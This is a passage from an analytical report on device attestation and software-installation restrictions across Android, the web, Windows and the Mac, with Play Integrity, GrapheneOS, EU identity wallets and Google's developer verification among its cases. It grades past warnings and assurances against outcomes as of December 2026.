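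In 2003, it was hard for a website to control which software its visitors used. Some banks' sites claimed to need Microsoft's browser, Internet Explorer, but people got around this by setting other browsers to identify themselves as Internet Explorer. The same trick worked when Microsoft's portal, MSN, briefly turned rival browsers away. Programmers had also worked out how Windows file servers communicate and written Samba, a free replacement that Windows PCs treat as a Windows server. All this was possible because a computer could not prove to another what it was running. Attestation provides that proof in a report the computer's owner can't forge. A service can require it for reasons other than security. Schoen's example was a site that wants to be certain its visitors see the advertisements.

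Some developers of trusted computing answered that attestation was voluntary because an owner could always decline. Schoen replied that once services could demand a report, owners would face "an enormous amount of pressure" to give one.

### A report the owner can overrule

Schoen's remedy, Owner Override, would have kept attestation but let an owner sitting at the machine tell it to report a configuration other than the real one. If a virus altered the banking software, the report would still show the change, because the owner had not told the machine to hide it, and the bank could refuse the connection. If the owner had deliberately installed a different browser, she could have the machine report the usual one. Malicious software could not use the override, which requires somebody to be physically present. An employer that owns its staff's computers would control the override and could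 still enforce its rules.

Schoen listed the drawbacks. Online games could not use attestation against cheats, and nobody could control what happened to data they sent to a stranger's computer. He also conceded that services would find it harder to protect people from their own mistakes.

That last drawback matters more now than it did in 2003. Banks worry about viruses on their customers' phones, but also about fraudsters who use their own phones and callers who talk customers into changing their settings. Owner Override would help the fraudsters, and callers could talk customers into using it. So it works well where the owner and the service want the same thing, but it removes most of what a bank or a game company wants from attestation. No major phone maker has adopted it. The nearest equivalent is an unofficial workaround in which hobbyists make altered phones pass attestation with signing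 keys leaked from other devices, until Google revokes the keys.

### What happens when an app asks

Google's first attestation service for apps was SafetyNet, which *AttestLens* (MacDonald and Herwig, 2026) dates to 2017. Many developers used it wrongly, for instance by checking the result on the phone, where the owner could change it. Google introduced a replacement, Play Integrity, in February 2022 and added a faster kind of request to it in July 2023. Google announced SafetyNet's retirement in June 2022 and shut it down in January 2025.

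A banking app might use Play Integrity like this:

1. The customer asks to transfer money. The app prepares a request, tied to that transfer by a one-time number or a hash.
2. Google's software on the phone gathers evidence about the phone and the app and sends it to Google's servers.
3. Google returns an encrypted, signed verdict.
4. The app forwards the verdict to the bank's server, which allows the transfer, asks for further proof or refuses.

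According to Google's *Overview of the Play Integrity API*, the app's own server decides how to respond to Google's integrity verdict. Google therefore never turns a customer away itself, and a bank that uses the API never has to decide which operating systems are trustworthy. If a customer complains, each company is likely to point to the other's role.

The main verdict is whether the phone is "certified", meaning that its maker has passed Google's compatibility tests and ships a version of Android that Google has approved. *Stronger threat detection, simpler integration* (Elliott and Lynch, 2025), by two product managers at Google, lists the others, which include whether the app is unmodified, whether the user installed or paid for it through Google Play, and whether another app could be capturing the screen. The Google Play check protects developers against pirated copies and favours Google's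 shop over others, but it has little to do with the phone's safety.

Android has an older, more general way to do the technical part, which Google has required of new phones since Android 8. An app asks the phone's secure hardware to create a key. The hardware returns a chain of certificates that identifies the app, the date of the last security update, and the fingerprint of the key that signed the operating system. The service checks the chain itself and compares the fingerprint with its own list. If the phone runs the maker's system, the start-up state in the certificate is "verified". If the owner installed another system and then locked the phone again, the state is "self-signed", and the service can accept or reject the fingerprint.

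Play Integrity's strongest verdict relies on the same hardware as direct hardware attestation. A bank that uses direct attestation can add an alternative operating system to its own list of accepted systems. Play Integrity limits the bank to systems Google has certified, unless it ignores the verdict.

To keep its own list, the bank has to add a fingerprint for each new phone model, watch for revoked keys and follow changes to Google's root certificates, one of which was due in February 2026. Elliott and Lynch point out that developers who rely on Play Integrity could ignore that change. Avoiding this work is a good reason for a small development team to choose Google's service, even if the team doesn't want to exclude anybody.

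### The patched phone that fails

The project behind GrapheneOS, a privacy-focused version of Android that people install on Google's Pixel phones, is a vocal critic of Play Integrity. GrapheneOS has no licence for Google's apps, and Play Integrity does not treat it as certified. The project's *Attestation compatibility guide* argues that GrapheneOS strengthens Android's security, so an app that bans it is "enforcing Google's business interests rather than security". The project asks developers to use hardware attestation instead, and publishes the fingerprints they need.

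Critics' best evidence that phone attestation serves control rather than security is the phones that pass it. A GrapheneOS user complained in an email to the European Commission that Google approved manufacturers' versions of Android as old as Android 5, which had gone eight years without a security update. A check meant to keep vulnerable phones away from bank accounts would reject phones running them.

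Google has partly answered the complaint. On phones with Android 13 or later, the "strong" verdict now requires recent security updates, and a bank that cares about patches can require that verdict. But each app's developer chooses which verdict to require, and the ordinary "device" verdict still accepts phones that are badly out of date. A service has a commercial reason to choose the device verdict, since it would lose many more customers by refusing every old phone than by refusing GrapheneOS. The complaint therefore holds for the device verdict. It doesn't show that Google designed the check to shut out competitors, because checking for the maker's unaltered software also catches emulators and tampered phones, which are what most fraud teams are looking for.

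Elliott and Lynch justify the service mostly as a defence against fraud, bots and cheating. They name Uber, TikTok, Stripe and the Indian payment company Paytm among its users, and write that apps using its features see 80% less unauthorised usage on average than other apps. That comparison doesn't adjust for other differences between the two groups, and developers who adopt Play Integrity probably take other precautions that account for some of the gap. "Unauthorised" is also broad, because the post applies "unauthorized access" to people who did not install or buy the app through Google Play. The advice to developers is cautious, however, and recommends collecting verdicts for a while without acting on them, then enforcing gradually and matching the response to the risk.

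### How many apps check

MacDonald and Herwig, computer scientists at William & Mary, made the largest public count of Android apps that use Google's attestation services, SafetyNet and Play Integrity. In April 2025 they collected 125,421 apps and searched the code of each for text specific to either service. About 90% contained none.

| Group | Apps | Refer to either service | Refer to Play Integrity |
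|---|---|---|---|
| Over a million downloads | 69,312 | 13.3% | 9.3% |
| "bank" in the package name | 12,847 | 10.3% | 2.5% |
| Government | 814 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| Games | 20,000 | 5.0% | 1.2% |

The researchers, who want apps to be secure, called these findings concerning. The findings look like good news for people with uncertified phones, but a count of apps is weak evidence of how often people encounter the check.

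The study counts each app once, however many people use it. Suppose a country has 90 small banking apps with 10,000 users each and 10 large ones with 5 million each, and only the large ones check. Then 10% of the apps check, but 98% of users face a check. Among apps in the study's random sample that used either service, Play Integrity was more common in the popular ones. It was in 20% of those with about a thousand downloads and more than half of those with a million or more.

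More than half of the government apps had also gone over two and a half years without an update, and three-quarters of the banking apps that used SafetyNet or Play Integrity referred only to SafetyNet, which no longer worked. Newer apps were more likely to refer to Play Integrity. About 1% of the random apps first published in 2019 and 2020 did so, compared with 14% of those from 2024, though the sample had only 155 apps from 2024.

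The search could also miss apps. It identified banking apps by the word "bank" in their technical names, which leaves out Revolut, for example. The researchers checked that their markers survive the usual Android tool for disguising code, but some banks buy stronger protection that could hide them altogether. The count also leaves out apps that inspect the phone by their own methods.

An app can contain Play Integrity's code without ever refusing anyone, so counting the apps that contain it can also overstate refusals. Of 7,323 such apps, 1,042 never called the code. In 2,393 of the 7,323, including some that never called it, the code appeared only inside components from other companies, often Google's sign-in service or its reCAPTCHA test for bots. There it mainly protects the component's servers. The study shows that most apps don't request a Play Integrity check, but it doesn't establish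 how many people would lose something they need if they changed their phone's operating system.

### Banks, payments and a car

Reports of refusals come mainly from users, so they show that refusals happen but not how often. The clearest case is paying by phone in shops, where Google Wallet's tap-to-pay does not work on GrapheneOS. Keverenge (2026), in *GrapheneOS calls out Google over the shortage of Google Wallet alternatives*, reports that substitutes exist in Europe, Australia, Japan and Latin America, but that there are few in North America, where about 35% of GrapheneOS users live.

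Some banks apply the check only to individual functions. According to anoni.net's *Wero payments and Play Integrity checks in the Dutch ASN Bank app* (2026), customers of ASN Bank reported that since mid-October its app had intermittently blocked payments through Wero, a European payment service, on systems without Google's certification. The app still opened and showed their accounts. The bank had announced nothing by 8 November. In an undated thread on GrapheneOS's user forum, a customer of ten banks wrote that seven offered a card reader as an alternative to the app, usually for a fee, and three required the app. European rules require two separate proofs of identity for many payments but do not require a phone, so banks that insist on the app do so by choice.

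This resembles Anderson's prediction about online payment without a trusted PC, but it happened on a different device and more than a decade later than he predicted. The match is also incomplete, because most of those banks gave customers another way to access their accounts.

The check has also reached products with no obvious link to fraud. Consumer Rights Wiki's *Google Play Integrity locks out alternative operating systems* (2026) records that Volkswagen's app stopped letting GrapheneOS users control their cars. Volkswagen's support staff said the app relied on "certified Android standards". People who unlock their cars by phone have an interest in the phone's security, which is a reason to check its operating system but doesn't justify accepting only the systems Google has approved.

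The Swiss bank Swissquote has added GrapheneOS to the operating systems its main app accepts by checking the hardware directly, according to a statement from the GrapheneOS project reposted as *Swissquote has launched official support for GrapheneOS for their main app*. The project said the bank could easily add other systems to the same code.

### Identity and age checks

Refusals by official apps matter more than refusals by banking apps, because people can't switch to another government. European Union states have to offer their residents a digital identity wallet, a phone app that holds official documents, by the end of 2026. EU law makes the wallet voluntary and forbids services from disadvantaging people who don't use it. This assurance resembles those Schoen encountered about trusted computing, and it is too early to tell whether it will hold.

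The dispute started with the sample wallet that the European Commission publishes for governments to copy. According to Consumer Rights Wiki, users asked its developers in February 2025 to remove Play Integrity because it shut out alternative operating systems and older phones. National wallets then took different approaches. Waag, a Dutch research institute for technology and society, found in 2026 that the Netherlands and Italy use Play Integrity unconditionally. In *Question regarding Android App Attestation*, on the German project's public tracker, a user quoted the project's documentation as requiring Google Play services.

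Switzerland, which is outside the EU, first planned to use Play Integrity and then dropped it. The Swiss Confederation's *swiyu wallet* (2025) gives three reasons: the service may collect extra data, it would make the state dependent on Google, and it would exclude people who don't use Google's services. The Swiss replacement requires four things:

- The phone's start-up lock is closed, and the system carries either the maker's signature or another one the government trusts.
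- The system's version and security updates meet a minimum.
- The secure hardware confirms all this with keys that nobody has revoked.
- The app carries the government's own signature.

The government also planned to offer the app outside Google Play. This is close to what GrapheneOS had asked for, and good evidence that a state can have a strict check without giving Google control of the list. An owner who builds her own version of Android would still fail the check unless the government trusted her signature.

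The Commission denies that it is pushing Google's service. In an August 2026 letter to a member of the public, *EU Digital Wallet and Digital Sovereignty feedback*, it wrote that the EU's rules neither require nor recommend any particular company's integrity check. They require each wallet's provider to be able to tell that a copy of the app is authentic. The sample wallet is only a demonstration, and each state is responsible for its own. Waag, however, wrote that the EU's technical framework does recommend attestation by Google, and that Italy had treated the recommendation as binding. The letter is stronger evidence of what the framework contains, but Waag's description of what governments did with it still stands.

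The same argument arose over the EU's app for proving age online. In July 2025 its documentation listed Play Integrity and Apple's equivalent, App Attest, as planned features. A GitHub user objected in *Do not add Google Play Integrity integration* that this would deepen Europe's dependence on American companies. Biometric Update reported that the developer, Scytales, responded that the checks would not depend on Google or Apple. According to heise online's *Too much Google*, the developers then replaced the reference with one to a general security standard. France, Spain, Italy, Denmark and Greece, the first countries to test the app, were free to adapt it.

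A year later the question was open again. Linuxiac's *EU Age Verification Project Mandates Hardware-Bound Attestation* (2026) quoted a project maintainer who called hardware-bound attestation "a requirement of this project". This requirement is weaker than it sounds, because it means only that the proof of age must sit in a protected chip so that people can't copy it to a friend's phone. A chip can do that whatever system the phone runs. The specification lets whoever deploys the app decide whether to use Play Integrity. But the issuers of these proofs should serve only apps on a list that the Commission keeps, so publishing the source code doesn't let volunteers run their own version with real credentials.

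No regulator is publicly known to have ruled on Play Integrity. Waag calls it a clear violation of the Digital Markets Act, the EU law that obliges the largest platforms to leave room for competitors, but no court has tested that view. One GrapheneOS user complained to the European Commission and posted its reply under the title *I complained to the European Comission Digital Markets Act Team*. Officials thanked the user and promised to take the point into account. In July 2026 the European Commission (2026) issued binding measures to Google under the same law, concerning rival AI assistants on Android and access to search data.

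The critics also disagree about the remedy. Several makers of alternative Android systems have begun a shared scheme called UnitedAttestation, which would certify their systems independently of Google. Johannsen, writing for the Swiss retailer digitec, reports that the GrapheneOS project rejects the scheme for replacing Google with a European gatekeeper and wants the EU to ban attestation altogether. In the meantime, the project asks apps to add its own system to their lists of accepted systems. As a stopgap, this is consistent with seeking a ban, but each app that agrees makes such lists more normal.

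### Web Environment Integrity

Android apps can use Play Integrity, but websites cannot. In spring 2023, four Google employees proposed to change that. *Web Environment Integrity Explainer* (Wiser, Benko and colleagues, 2023) describes the idea. On 8 May, Wiser told the developers of Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, that the team wanted to build it (*Intent to Prototype*, 2023).

The design closely followed Play Integrity. A web page would request a token from the browser, which would pass the request to an "attester". On Android, the attester would be Google's own software. It would sign a statement about the device and the browser, and the site's server would check the signature and use the statement to determine its response. 9to5Google listed intended uses including detecting fake engagement on social media, automated ad clicks, mass account creation and cheating in web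 games.

The proposers knew that sites might use the tokens to lock people out, and offered a safeguard called a holdback. In perhaps 5% or 10% of cases, the browser would withhold the token even from an approved device. A site that refused everyone without a token would then lose that share of its genuine visitors, which would discourage it from doing so. Sites could still analyze their traffic in bulk, because a 10% holdback wouldn't leave a large group of visitors with no tokens at all.

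The holdback protected people only while browsers kept it, and sites would press for its removal because it got in their way. According to minutes published by W3C, the proposers conceded at a meeting that September that the holdback had not gone far enough and that neither browsers nor users had an incentive to maintain it.

EFF had predicted that the feature was likely to make some websites block everyone without an "approved" operating system and browser, and that it would make it harder for new browsers to enter the market. It noted that Google's staff had acknowledged the second danger. On 2 November 2023 Google (2023) announced that the Chrome team was no longer considering the proposal. It kept a smaller piece, the WebView Media Integrity API, which it planned to pilot with a few media companies. The API lets a video player embedded in an Android app check the app around it, but does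 not work on pages in an ordinary browser.

People protested quickly and Google withdrew the proposal within six months, so the case is better evidence that warnings can work than that the warnings were wrong. It also helped that the proposal was public and optional, and that competing browsers could refuse to adopt it.

### Checks that reached websites anyway

Apple had introduced a similar system, Private Access Tokens, a year earlier with far less protest. Mozilla (2026), the maker of the Firefox browser, explains that an Apple device proves to Apple that it is genuine and receives a limited batch of one-time tokens. The device can give one to a website, typically to skip a puzzle, and the site can't link that visit to any other. Mozilla praises the privacy but objects to the dependence on Apple, because a token shows that the visitor's device follows Apple's rules on acceptable software.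 Visitors without tokens usually just get the puzzle, so the system makes browsing easier for some people more than it shuts out the rest.

Mozilla writes that bots now solve CAPTCHA puzzles faster and more reliably than people, so websites are looking for another test. Google's answer is a version of reCAPTCHA that in certain cases shows a QR code for the visitor to scan with a phone, according to heise online's *Google's new reCAPTCHA*. Scanning it on Android requires Google Play services. Android Authority's *Google's next-gen reCAPTCHA system could spell trouble for de-Googled phones* (2026) concluded in May that phones without them fail by default. PiunikaWeb (2026) found an archived copy of Google's help page showing a similar requirement in October 2025, seven months before the press noticed.

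This is much of what EFF feared, though it arrived through a bot test that websites already used rather than a new browser feature. It is also narrower, because sites choose when to show the code, an iPhone can scan it, and people at a desktop computer can use any browser if they have an accepted phone with them. Nobody has counted the sites that deny access to people who fail the scan.

Mozilla has sketched an alternative that doesn't depend on the visitor's device. Bots do harm by acting in bulk, so a site needs only to limit how much each visitor does and tie that limit to something that is expensive for an attacker to acquire in large numbers. A paid subscription or a long-held account would serve as well as an expensive phone. Under the proposal, PACT, a service that already knows the user would issue anonymous tokens, which would show another site that the visitor was within its limit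 without revealing who had vouched for them. Mozilla worked on the design with Cloudflare and the Chrome team in May 2026, and much of it is unfinished. People without a suitable account would still have to solve puzzles or register.

Attestation is spreading to desktop apps. Tsai (2026), in *Attestation News*, quotes a developer who welcomed the arrival of App Attest on the Mac with macOS 27 because it would let him protect the servers behind his app. Tsai also quotes the GrapheneOS project's forecast that these systems will "increasingly lock out hardware and OS competition" over the long term.

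### Scores

Schoen wrote mostly about what services *could* do with attestation, so the table includes only his firm claim about pressure on owners. The table leaves out the holdback because the feature it was meant to limit never shipped.

| Type | Source | Claim | Made | Grade in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Schoen | Owners face enormous pressure to give attestations | 2003 | Partly true: on phones, from some banks, payment services and identity apps; on PCs, mainly from games |
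| Warning | EFF | Some websites block people without approved systems | 2023 | Came about by another route: a reCAPTCHA check that phones without Google's software fail, on an unknown number of sites |
| Warning | EFF | Web Environment Integrity raises the barrier for new browsers | 2023 | Did not come true: Google withdrew it |
| Warning | GrapheneOS, quoted by Tsai | Attestation increasingly locks out rival systems and hardware | 2026 | Not yet due: the forecast is for the long term |
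| Assurance | Google | Chrome drops Web Environment Integrity | 2023 | Came true so far |
| Assurance | Google, quoted by 9to5Google | The replacement works only inside apps | 2023 | Came true so far |
| Assurance | Scytales, reported by Biometric Update | The EU age app's checks do not depend on Google or Apple | 2025 | Partly true: the specification does not require their services, but national versions may use them |
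| Assurance | Swiss Confederation | The Swiss wallet does without Play Integrity | 2025 | Came true so far |

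## Rules that only approved software may be installed

Attestation lets a service reject a device. The maker of an operating system can act earlier, by making the device block programs from unapproved developers. Windows, macOS and Android originally let owners install whatever they liked. Since 2012 critics have warned that these systems would come to resemble the iPhone, whose owners could for most of its history get apps only from Apple's store.

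### Signatures, warnings and blocks

All of these rules rely on code signing, in which the device checks the developer's signature on a program before installing or opening it. What a signature proves depends on who vouches for the key. On Android, developers traditionally made their own keys and nobody vouched for them. PrivSec.dev's *F-Droid Security Issues* explains that the phone stores the key used when an app is first installed and accepts only updates signed with the same one. A stranger therefore can't replace an installed banking app with a forgery, and the developer doesn't need anyone's permission.

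On Windows and the Mac, developers need a certificate tied to a verified identity if they don't want customers to see a security warning. Commercial issuers sell these certificates for Windows, and Apple issues its own for the Mac. Apple also asks developers to upload each program for an automatic malware scan, which it calls notarization.

When a program lacks the required signature, the system can respond in one of these ways:

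- *A warning.* Since Windows 8, Windows has shown a message when it doesn't recognise a downloaded program. The "Run anyway" button is one click away in the same window.
- *A block with a way round.* The program won't open until the owner changes a setting somewhere else, restarts the device or connects it to a computer.
- *A block without a way round.* Windows RT tablets had one. So do iPhones sold in the United States, apart from arrangements for developers and employers. In the European Union, the law has obliged Apple to allow other stores since 2024.

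Installation blocks that users can bypass are the hardest to judge. A bypass that takes a day is a nuisance to a programmer, but it will stop most people who have just received a link to an app. The inconvenience is usually deliberate, because a fraudster on the telephone can talk a victim through a bypass that takes two taps. Schoen's Owner Override had the same weakness, since a fraudster could talk an owner into using it.

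### Two forecasts about Windows

In July 2012, Gabe Newell told a conference in Seattle that Windows 8, then three months from release, was a "catastrophe for everyone in the PC space". Newell runs Valve, the company behind the Steam game store. Windows 8 introduced a new kind of app that ordinary users could get only from Microsoft's store, although they could still install older programs from anywhere.

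PC Gamer's *Gabe Newell* quotes Newell describing a "strong temptation to close the platform", but he did not say that Microsoft would give in to it. People nonetheless remember the speech as a prediction that Microsoft would close the PC. Newell did predict that some top-tier PC makers would leave the market and that profit margins would collapse. According to Engadget's *Gabe Newell* (2012), he added "if that's true" before explaining why Valve wanted Linux as an alternative. bit-tech's *Valve's Gabe Newell calls Windows 8 a 'catastrophe'* quotes him saying that Valve had been a "free rider" on the open PC and now had to help keep platforms open.

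Sony sold its PC business in 2014, but Lenovo, HP and Dell stayed in the market. PC sales were falling as people bought tablets and phones, so Windows 8 can explain only part of Sony's exit. Microsoft closed Windows completely to unapproved software only on the RT tablets, which it soon abandoned.

Tim Sweeney, co-founder of the games company Epic, made a much bolder forecast. *Is Microsoft Trying to Monopolize PC Gaming?* (Morris, 2016) reported that in March 2016 he accused Microsoft of trying to monopolise PC game development. His target was the Universal Windows Platform (UWP), a newer and more restricted way of writing Windows programs than Win32, which nearly every existing PC game used. GamesIndustry.biz's *Tim Sweeney blasts Microsoft's aggressive new UWP initiative* quotes Kevin Gallo of Microsoft calling UWP a "fully open ecosystem" that any store could support. Gallo added that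 Windows 10 already let people install these apps from outside the official store, known as side-loading, by default.

That July, Sweeney predicted in an interview with *Edge* magazine that Microsoft would persuade everybody to use UWP, then phase out Win32, after which forcing all programs through its own store would be "a small leap". According to PC Gamer's *Tim Sweeney thinks Microsoft will make Steam "progressively worse"*, he expected Microsoft to "force-patch Windows 10 to make Steam progressively worse and more broken" over five years, until people gave up on it. He acknowledged that Microsoft might not be competent enough to succeed. Microsoft told Game Informer that UWP was open and that there was still work to do (*Epic's Tim Sweeney Predicts Dystopian Gaming Future In Which Microsoft Crushes Steam*, 2016).

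Windows 10 S, released in 2017, ran only programs from Microsoft's store, but owners could switch to ordinary Windows, and most PCs never had it. In May 2019, however, Microsoft announced that it would sell more of its own games on Steam and that its store would accept Win32 games. With Windows 11, in October 2021, Microsoft opened its store to ordinary programs of all kinds and to rival stores, including Epic's. Steam's peak number of simultaneous users more than doubled between 2016 and 2021. Sweeney's forecast had not come true by his own deadline and still has not.

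Smart App Control, a security feature Microsoft added to Windows 11 in 2022, is the closest Windows now comes to allowing only approved software. It is separate from the Microsoft Store and blocks any program that has no valid signature and that Microsoft's servers don't recognise as safe. The owner can't exempt individual programs but can turn the whole feature off.

Valve, meanwhile, spent heavily on Linux as a hedge. It released Steam for Linux in 2013, and from 2015 PC makers offered Linux-based consoles called Steam Machines, which sold poorly. In 2018 Valve released Proton, which runs Windows games on Linux by translating their requests to Windows into ones Linux can handle. In 2022 it released the Steam Deck, a handheld console that depends on Proton.

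Valve's work on Linux probably didn't stop Microsoft. When Microsoft changed course in 2019, fewer than 1% of Steam users ran Linux, so it had little reason to fear that many players would leave Windows. UWP was already failing because few game developers wanted it. Microsoft had also given up on Windows phones, which removed much of the reason for writing one app for every Windows device. Valve's hold over PC players probably mattered more than its work on Linux, since Microsoft could sell more games on Steam, where the players already were.

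The investment may matter more from now on. If Microsoft made Steam unbearable on Windows today, players could move to Linux, which runs most of their games but not those whose anti-cheat software excludes it.

### The Mac since Gatekeeper

Apple announced Gatekeeper in February 2012 as part of OS X Mountain Lion. *OS X Mountain Lion Limits Apps to Mac App Store, Signed Apps* (2012) describes three settings: apps from the Mac App Store only, apps from the store and from developers with an Apple certificate, or apps from anywhere. Apple made the middle setting the default. Gatekeeper checks downloaded software, so people could still run programs they had compiled themselves. About every two to four years since then, Apple has made it harder to run other unapproved programs.

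| Year | What Apple changed | What an owner could still do |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | The Mac blocks unsigned downloads by default | Control-click the program and choose "Open", or allow apps from anywhere |
| 2016 | The "Anywhere" setting disappears from the menu | Control-click, or bring the setting back with a typed command |
| 2019–20 | Signed programs from outside the store also need notarization | Control-click |
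| 2020 | Programs written for Apple's new processors need some kind of signature | Create one on the Mac, free and without Apple |
| 2024 | Control-clicking no longer overrides the block | Approve the program in System Settings |

Notarization made developers pay to distribute their software, because it requires a membership that costs $99 a year. *OS Deprecation*, from the German art and media centre ZKM, describes the effect on hobbyists, researchers and artists who had given their tools away for years. Abandoned programs fared worse, because nobody was left to pay the fee or submit them.

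The 2024 change, in macOS Sequoia, annoyed developers most. MacRumors' *macOS Sequoia Makes It Harder to Override Gatekeeper Security* (2024) reported that owners now had to open the Privacy and Security settings to run software that Apple had not notarized, instead of Control-clicking it. "Apple keeps twisting the screw to lock down the Mac," wrote the developer Jeff Johnson (quoted in Tsai, 2024). iDownloadBlog answered that the change had nothing to do with locking down the Mac, because attackers had been telling victims to Control-click malware. That is plausible, but attackers soon began telling victims to paste a command into the Mac's Terminal, which Gatekeeper does not check in the same way. If Apple responds to each new trick by removing another shortcut, the Mac could become very restricted without anyone at Apple intending it.

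Certificates also let Apple disable a program after people have installed it. The Eclectic Light Company's *A Short History of Malware Protection in macOS* (2021) traces how the Mac moved from checking a stored list of cancelled certificates to checking with a server over the internet. In August 2020 Apple wrongly cancelled the certificate of an established developer, Charlie Monroe, and his programs stopped opening on customers' Macs. Apple apologised and restored it. Tsai's *Posts Tagged "Gatekeeper"* lists this episode and, two weeks later, a more serious one, in which Apple moved to cut Epic off from its developer tools after Epic broke the App Store's payment rules on the iPhone. Epic could no longer sign updates to Fortnite for the Mac, where those rules didn't apply to it, and one mode of the game became unplayable there. Apple's security certificate was thus used in a commercial dispute,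 which is step 5 of lock-in.

In November 2020 a fault in Apple's servers made programs slow to open on Macs around the world. Apple promised several changes within a year, including a setting that would let owners opt out of the online check that had caused the delays. Apple did not add the setting by the deadline and later removed the promise from its support page.

Apple has not limited the Mac to software from its own store. When Steve Jobs introduced the Mac App Store in October 2010, he said it would be the best place to find apps but not the only one, and Apple's *Review Gatekeeper security technology and runtime protection* still explains how the Mac handles programs from elsewhere. Apple has had a motive to go further. In 2021 its software chief, Craig Federighi, told the court hearing Epic's lawsuit that the Mac had more malware than Apple found acceptable. But Apple needs developers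 to write iPhone apps on Macs, and developers need to run code that nobody has approved. Large companies such as Adobe also sell their Mac programs directly. Those interests are probably why Apple still allows software from outside the store.

### Android's identity check

Android phones have always allowed side-loading once the owner dismisses a warning. On 25 August 2025 Google announced that certified phones would block apps whose developers had not registered with it, wherever the app came from. To register, a developer pays a fee, proves their identity, lists the app's identifiers and shows that they hold its signing key. The phone checks at installation whether the app's identifier and key are registered. In *Android Developer Verification Discourse*, the developer agnostic-apollo wrote that Google Play had required similar checks since July 2023, and objected that the only remaining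 way to install an unregistered app was the Android Debug Bridge (ADB), a tool that usually involves connecting the phone to a computer.

F-Droid, a volunteer-run store for free and open-source apps, wrote that September that the rule would end the project as its users knew it. F-Droid builds most of its apps itself and signs them with its own keys. If an app's developer registers only the key used on Google Play, F-Droid's copy doesn't match the registered key. F-Droid cannot make volunteer developers register, and it argued that registering their apps in its own name would amount to seizing them. *Open-Source Android Apps at Risk Under Google's New Decree* (Ticong, 2025) reports that a board member, Marc Prud'hommeaux, warned that Google was creating a "choke point". Google replied on its developers' blog that side-loading was "not going away".

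In November 2025 Google gave ground, saying that it had listened to developers and experienced users. It would build an "advanced flow" for installing unregistered apps without a computer, and in March 2026 it published the details. As Simons (2026), in *Android's controversial sideloading rules go global in January*, describes it, the owner does this:

1. Open the phone's developer options and allow apps from unverified developers.
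2. Unlock the phone again and confirm that nobody is applying pressure.
3. Restart the phone.
4. Wait 24 hours.
5. Return to the setting and allow such apps for seven days or indefinitely.

The restart cuts off a caller or anyone watching the screen, and the wait gives the victim time to talk to somebody else. Google had described a scam common in Southeast Asia, in which a caller claims the victim's bank account is in danger and talks her into installing a "verification" app that reads the codes her bank sends. A delay seems well suited to this scam because it depends on panic. The owner goes through the process only once, rather than for each app. Keverenge (2026) notes in *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* that installing through ADB involves no wait.

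Google's statistical case is weaker. Forsythe (2026), writing for Google in *Android developer verification*, says the company found over 90 times more malware from side-loaded sources than on Google Play. Google's 2025 announcement put the figure at 50. Either figure shows that side-loading is riskier on average, but the average combines F-Droid, which builds apps from published code, with links in scam messages. The ratio also doesn't show how much malware an identity check would stop. Google argues that criminals now return under a new name as soon as it removes their app, and that registration will slow them down. Keep Android Open, a campaign against the rule, answers that malware authors can register too, and that Google's Play Protect scanner already looks for malicious code regardless of who wrote it. Both arguments can be right, because malware authors could register with stolen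 identities but would need a new one each time Google removed their app.

Enforcement began on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, on phones with Android 7 or later. Its initial scope was narrower than the original announcement had implied. *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it covers seven participating stores, including Google Play and Samsung's Galaxy Store. The worldwide rollout starts with the same stores in January 2027 and extends to every other source over several months. The rule therefore does not yet apply to F-Droid or to the sources where Google finds most of the malware. Fraud figures from the first four countries cannot yet show whether it works.

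Google also says that registered apps now account for over 99% of Android installations, so most people won't notice the change, but that doesn't help users of the remaining apps. In August, Google introduced free accounts for students and hobbyists that require no government ID. Account holders can share an app with up to 50 devices, enough for a family or a small club.

In August 2026, the front page of Keep Android Open's *Your phone is about to stop being yours* announced a block on "every app and every device, worldwide, with no opt-out". Google's developer verification rule does not cover phones without its certification, including those running GrapheneOS, although these phones fail many Play Integrity checks. The Hacker News' *Google Sets Sept. 30 Deadline for Android Developer Verification in Four Countries* (2026) gives F-Droid's estimate that certified phones make up more than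 95% of Android devices outside China, so "every device" is only a small exaggeration there.

"No opt-out" is the larger error. Further down the same page, the campaign lists the nine steps of the advanced flow and calls it a trap door. The campaign correctly noted that Google had not yet released the feature, but Google had begun to do so by the end of September. The protest deserves part of the credit for the advanced flow, since Google's original plan had no such route on the phone itself.

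The campaign's argument about who controls the exception is stronger. The advanced flow is part of Google Play services, which Google can update without a new version of Android or the owner's consent, so Google could lengthen the wait or remove the option. In July 2026 F-Droid likened the verifying service to malware because owners cannot disable or remove it. The comparison is polemical, but an owner who tells the service to let unregistered apps through does have to rely on Google to keep honouring that choice. The Mac is a partial precedent, since Apple kept a way round for 14 years but made it steadily more awkward.

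F-Droid is still preparing for a future on Android. In the week before enforcement began, Mehta (2026) reported in *F-Droid's biggest update in a decade is coming despite Google's sideloading crackdown* that it had completely rewritten its app. Whether the store can keep attracting new users will depend on how many of them complete the advanced flow and how many of its developers register.

### Scores

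The table includes the prediction that Microsoft would close Windows because people often attribute it to Newell, though he never quite said it. It omits Johnson's remark about the Mac because he described a general direction without naming a specific event.

| Type | Source | Claim | Due | Grade in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Newell, 2012 | Microsoft closes Windows to competitors | No date | Did not come true, except on Windows RT tablets |
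| Warning | Newell, 2012 | Some top-tier PC makers leave the market | No date | Partly true: Sony left, and the largest makers stayed |
| Warning | Sweeney, 2016 | Windows updates make Steam steadily worse | 2021 | Did not come true |
| Assurance | Microsoft, 2016 | Any store can carry UWP apps | No date | Came true so far, though few stores wanted them |
| Assurance | Apple, 2010 | The Mac App Store is not the only source of apps | No date | Came true so far |
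| Assurance | Apple, 2020 | Owners can opt out of online certificate checks | 2021 | Did not come true |
| Warning | F-Droid, 2025 | Developer verification ends the project as users know it | No date | Not yet due: the rule doesn't cover F-Droid yet |
| Warning | Keep Android Open, 2026 | Phones block unregistered apps with no opt-out | 2027 | Not yet due: Google now offers an opt-out |
| Assurance | Google, 2025 | Side-loading is not going away | No date | Came true so far, before the rule reaches side-loaded apps |

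## How often the warnings and the assurances proved right

Across the five disputes, named critics made 36 warnings specific enough to grade, and makers and sponsors made 17 assurances. Seven of the warnings are not yet due. Of the other 29, three came true, seven came partly true, seven came about by other means than predicted, and twelve did not come true. The assurances did better, with ten holding so far, five holding in part and two failing. But an assurance holds as long as nothing changes, which is usually more likely than change.

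### The combined table

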